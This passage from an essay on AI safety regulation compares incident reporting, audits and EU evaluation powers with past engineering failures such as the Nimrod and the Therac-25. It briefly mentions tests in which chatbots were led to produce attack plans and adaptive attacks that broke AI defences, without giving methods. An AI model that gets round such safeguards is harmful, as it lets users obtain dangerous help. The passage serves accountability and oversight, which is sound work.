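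A bypass is therefore not reportable if nobody has yet used it to hurt anyone. If an outsider tells a developer that its new weapons filter fails, the developer has no duty under either law to tell the state or the public, and it can leave its claim about the filter on its website. GAO's tests, in which four leading chatbots produced attack plans, would not have triggered a report either. This threshold is wrong for adversarial hazards, because a warning does the most good between the discovery of a bypass and its first harmful use.

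The public also won't see the reports that developers do file, because both states exempt them from public-records law. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. A developer has to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. It does not have to name an earlier fix that should have prevented the incident. Without that detail, even an official with every report would struggle to calculate how often fixes fail, so adding one question about earlier fixes to the form would help a great deal.

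Developers' reports also depend on what developers believe. After the Marietta overdose, AECL told the hospital that its machine could not have done what the physicist suspected, and the FDA seems not to have heard of the case for ten months. A reporting deadline for AECL would have changed little, but a report from the hospital could have warned the hospital in Yakima. California and New York accept reports from the public, but officials are only required to review developers' reports.

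### Audits and government tests

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, is the first of these state laws to require outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state regulation of AI developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, but the final law does not. Those audits would have started in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a second California State Assembly analysis.

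From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

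The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the section of the law on frameworks and disclosure. If a developer promises in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that the tests took place. The law doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether the tests were any good. Ford's audit had the same limit, since it could find missing software but not software that didn't work.

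The Illinois law allows a more demanding audit, because the section that auditors must check compliance with also bans misleading statements. An auditor can't judge whether "our safeguards reliably block such requests" is misleading without looking at the evidence for it, and perhaps trying a few attacks. The law also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". How far auditors go will depend on professional standards that hardly exist yet, and on whether they want to be rehired. The law bans fees tied to results, but it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

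An audit that only checked records would have caught some of the failures described earlier. Anyone who compared the Paris DC-10's door with its maintenance records, for example, could have seen that the support plate was missing. The same audit would have passed most of the AI defences that adaptive attacks later broke, because their designers had run the tests they reported.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind the main chatbots. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or to its source code. It may do this when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can fine a developer that refuses access or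 supplies misleading information.

This power comes closest of them all to the re-tests that exposed weak defences, because officials can attack the model instead of reading about attacks on it. GAO's testers had only ordinary public access. An evaluator who knew how a filter worked, and who could name the developer when publishing the result, would provide much better evidence about a specific claim. But the Commission can choose whether to use the power, and nobody could calculate a failure rate unless it did so regularly, including on models that nobody has complained about.

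| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days from discovery | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
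| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk | Commission may evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Some developers have invited outside evaluation without a law requiring it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes work on OpenAI's premises and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. It could produce better evidence than a compliance audit because these organisations specialise in testing models. But OpenAI chose them and can end the arrangement, and a developer with something to hide would not set up one like it.

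### Safety cases and the Nimrod

An auditor or evaluator needs to know what the developer is arguing, and a safety case sets this out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI was still working on a framework for such documents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards that a safety case could cover, including monitoring and isolated environments for models under research.

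The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review for the British government, examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

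Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise to document that belief, and it missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems presented its part of the work as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified".

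An AI developer may be even more tempted to write this kind of document, because it wants to train or release the model, needs a safety case to do so, and has its own staff write the case. In a 2011 paper on safety cases, Leveson argued that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should instead try to show it is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that Haddon-Cave blamed the people who did the work rather than the method. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss, and he recommended keeping the documents but improving them and renaming them "risk cases". A written argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge. Anyone who read the list of Nimrod hazards could have asked why so many were still open. An outside engineer who read AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 could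 have objected, two years before the first overdose, that it left out programming errors.

The reply is convincing only if the safety case has a hostile reader, someone who is free to reject the argument and has some reason to want to. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but its involvement did not prevent the loss of the aircraft. A safety case read only by its authors and their managers is little better than an internal memo, and it may be worse if it leads people to assume that somebody else has checked.

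### The case for lighter rules

Complying with safety rules costs money, and the American rules differ from state to state. A developer may soon have to meet one reporting deadline in California and another in New York and Illinois, and pay part of what those two states spend on running their schemes. The $500 million threshold spares small companies the most expensive duties, and large developers can afford an audit. Specialists who can tell whether a model's safeguards work are scarcer than money, and checking whether a company published its framework on time leaves them less time to attack the safeguards. This is a good argument against audits that check only paperwork, but not against outside tests.

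Premature rules can also preserve bad methods. If a 2018 law had required image classifiers to pass the standard attacks of the day, developers would have had an official reason to keep using tests that a classifier could pass by masking its gradients. SB 53 handles this problem fairly well, because it lets developers choose their tests and requires California's Department of Technology to review key definitions every year.

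Publishing details may also help attackers. Hackers already use patches to find vulnerabilities, and a list of a filter's known gaps would be even easier to use. All three state laws allow redactions for security. Redactions make a claim harder to check, but a developer can show the sensitive part to an outside tester and publish the rest.

A more serious worry is that companies will respond by saying less. The laws punish a developer for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework carries the least legal risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU's rules, states that the company expects its approach to keep evolving. A framework containing only such statements would be impossible to violate, though the statement itself is reasonable for a fast-moving technology. New York's drafters seem to have seen the problem, since their law requires a developer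 to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

People who support these laws disagree about how much silence to expect. One view, in the discussion under the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that companies already have every reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The post's author replies that an incentive can always get stronger, but still thinks penalties for bad-faith falsehoods do more good than harm if developers must also disclose enough detail. That condition seems right. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators whenever they release a new frontier model, so complete silence is illegal, but a very thin summary may be legal.

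Deterring some claims would be a benefit of these rules. If the threat of a fine makes a company write "we blocked the attacks we know about" instead of "we solved the problem", readers lose no true information. The rules also don't have to delay a useful partial fix, because a developer can install a filter today and wait for the outside tests before announcing what it achieves.

Not all AI companies oppose regulation. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. A company that already pays for testing has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too, but that doesn't make these proposals bad.

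### What a checkable claim contains

No law is needed for a developer to write a claim that others can check. It would fit on a page and state:

- The hazard, in words that a tester can apply. "Usable instructions for building a bomb" is testable, and "harmful content" is not.
- The scope, including the products, versions, languages and period covered. X's claim about Grok needed a sentence on whether it applied to the private chatbot.
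- The tests, with the number and kind of attacks, the time allowed, the number that succeeded, and how many deliberately planted failures the testers caught.
- The testers, including who paid them, what they knew about the fix, and whether they could publish a bad result.
- The known gaps, such as a language nobody tested or an attack that still works, with sensitive details left out.
- The result that would make the developer withdraw the claim, such as one outsider getting the instructions with less than a day's work.
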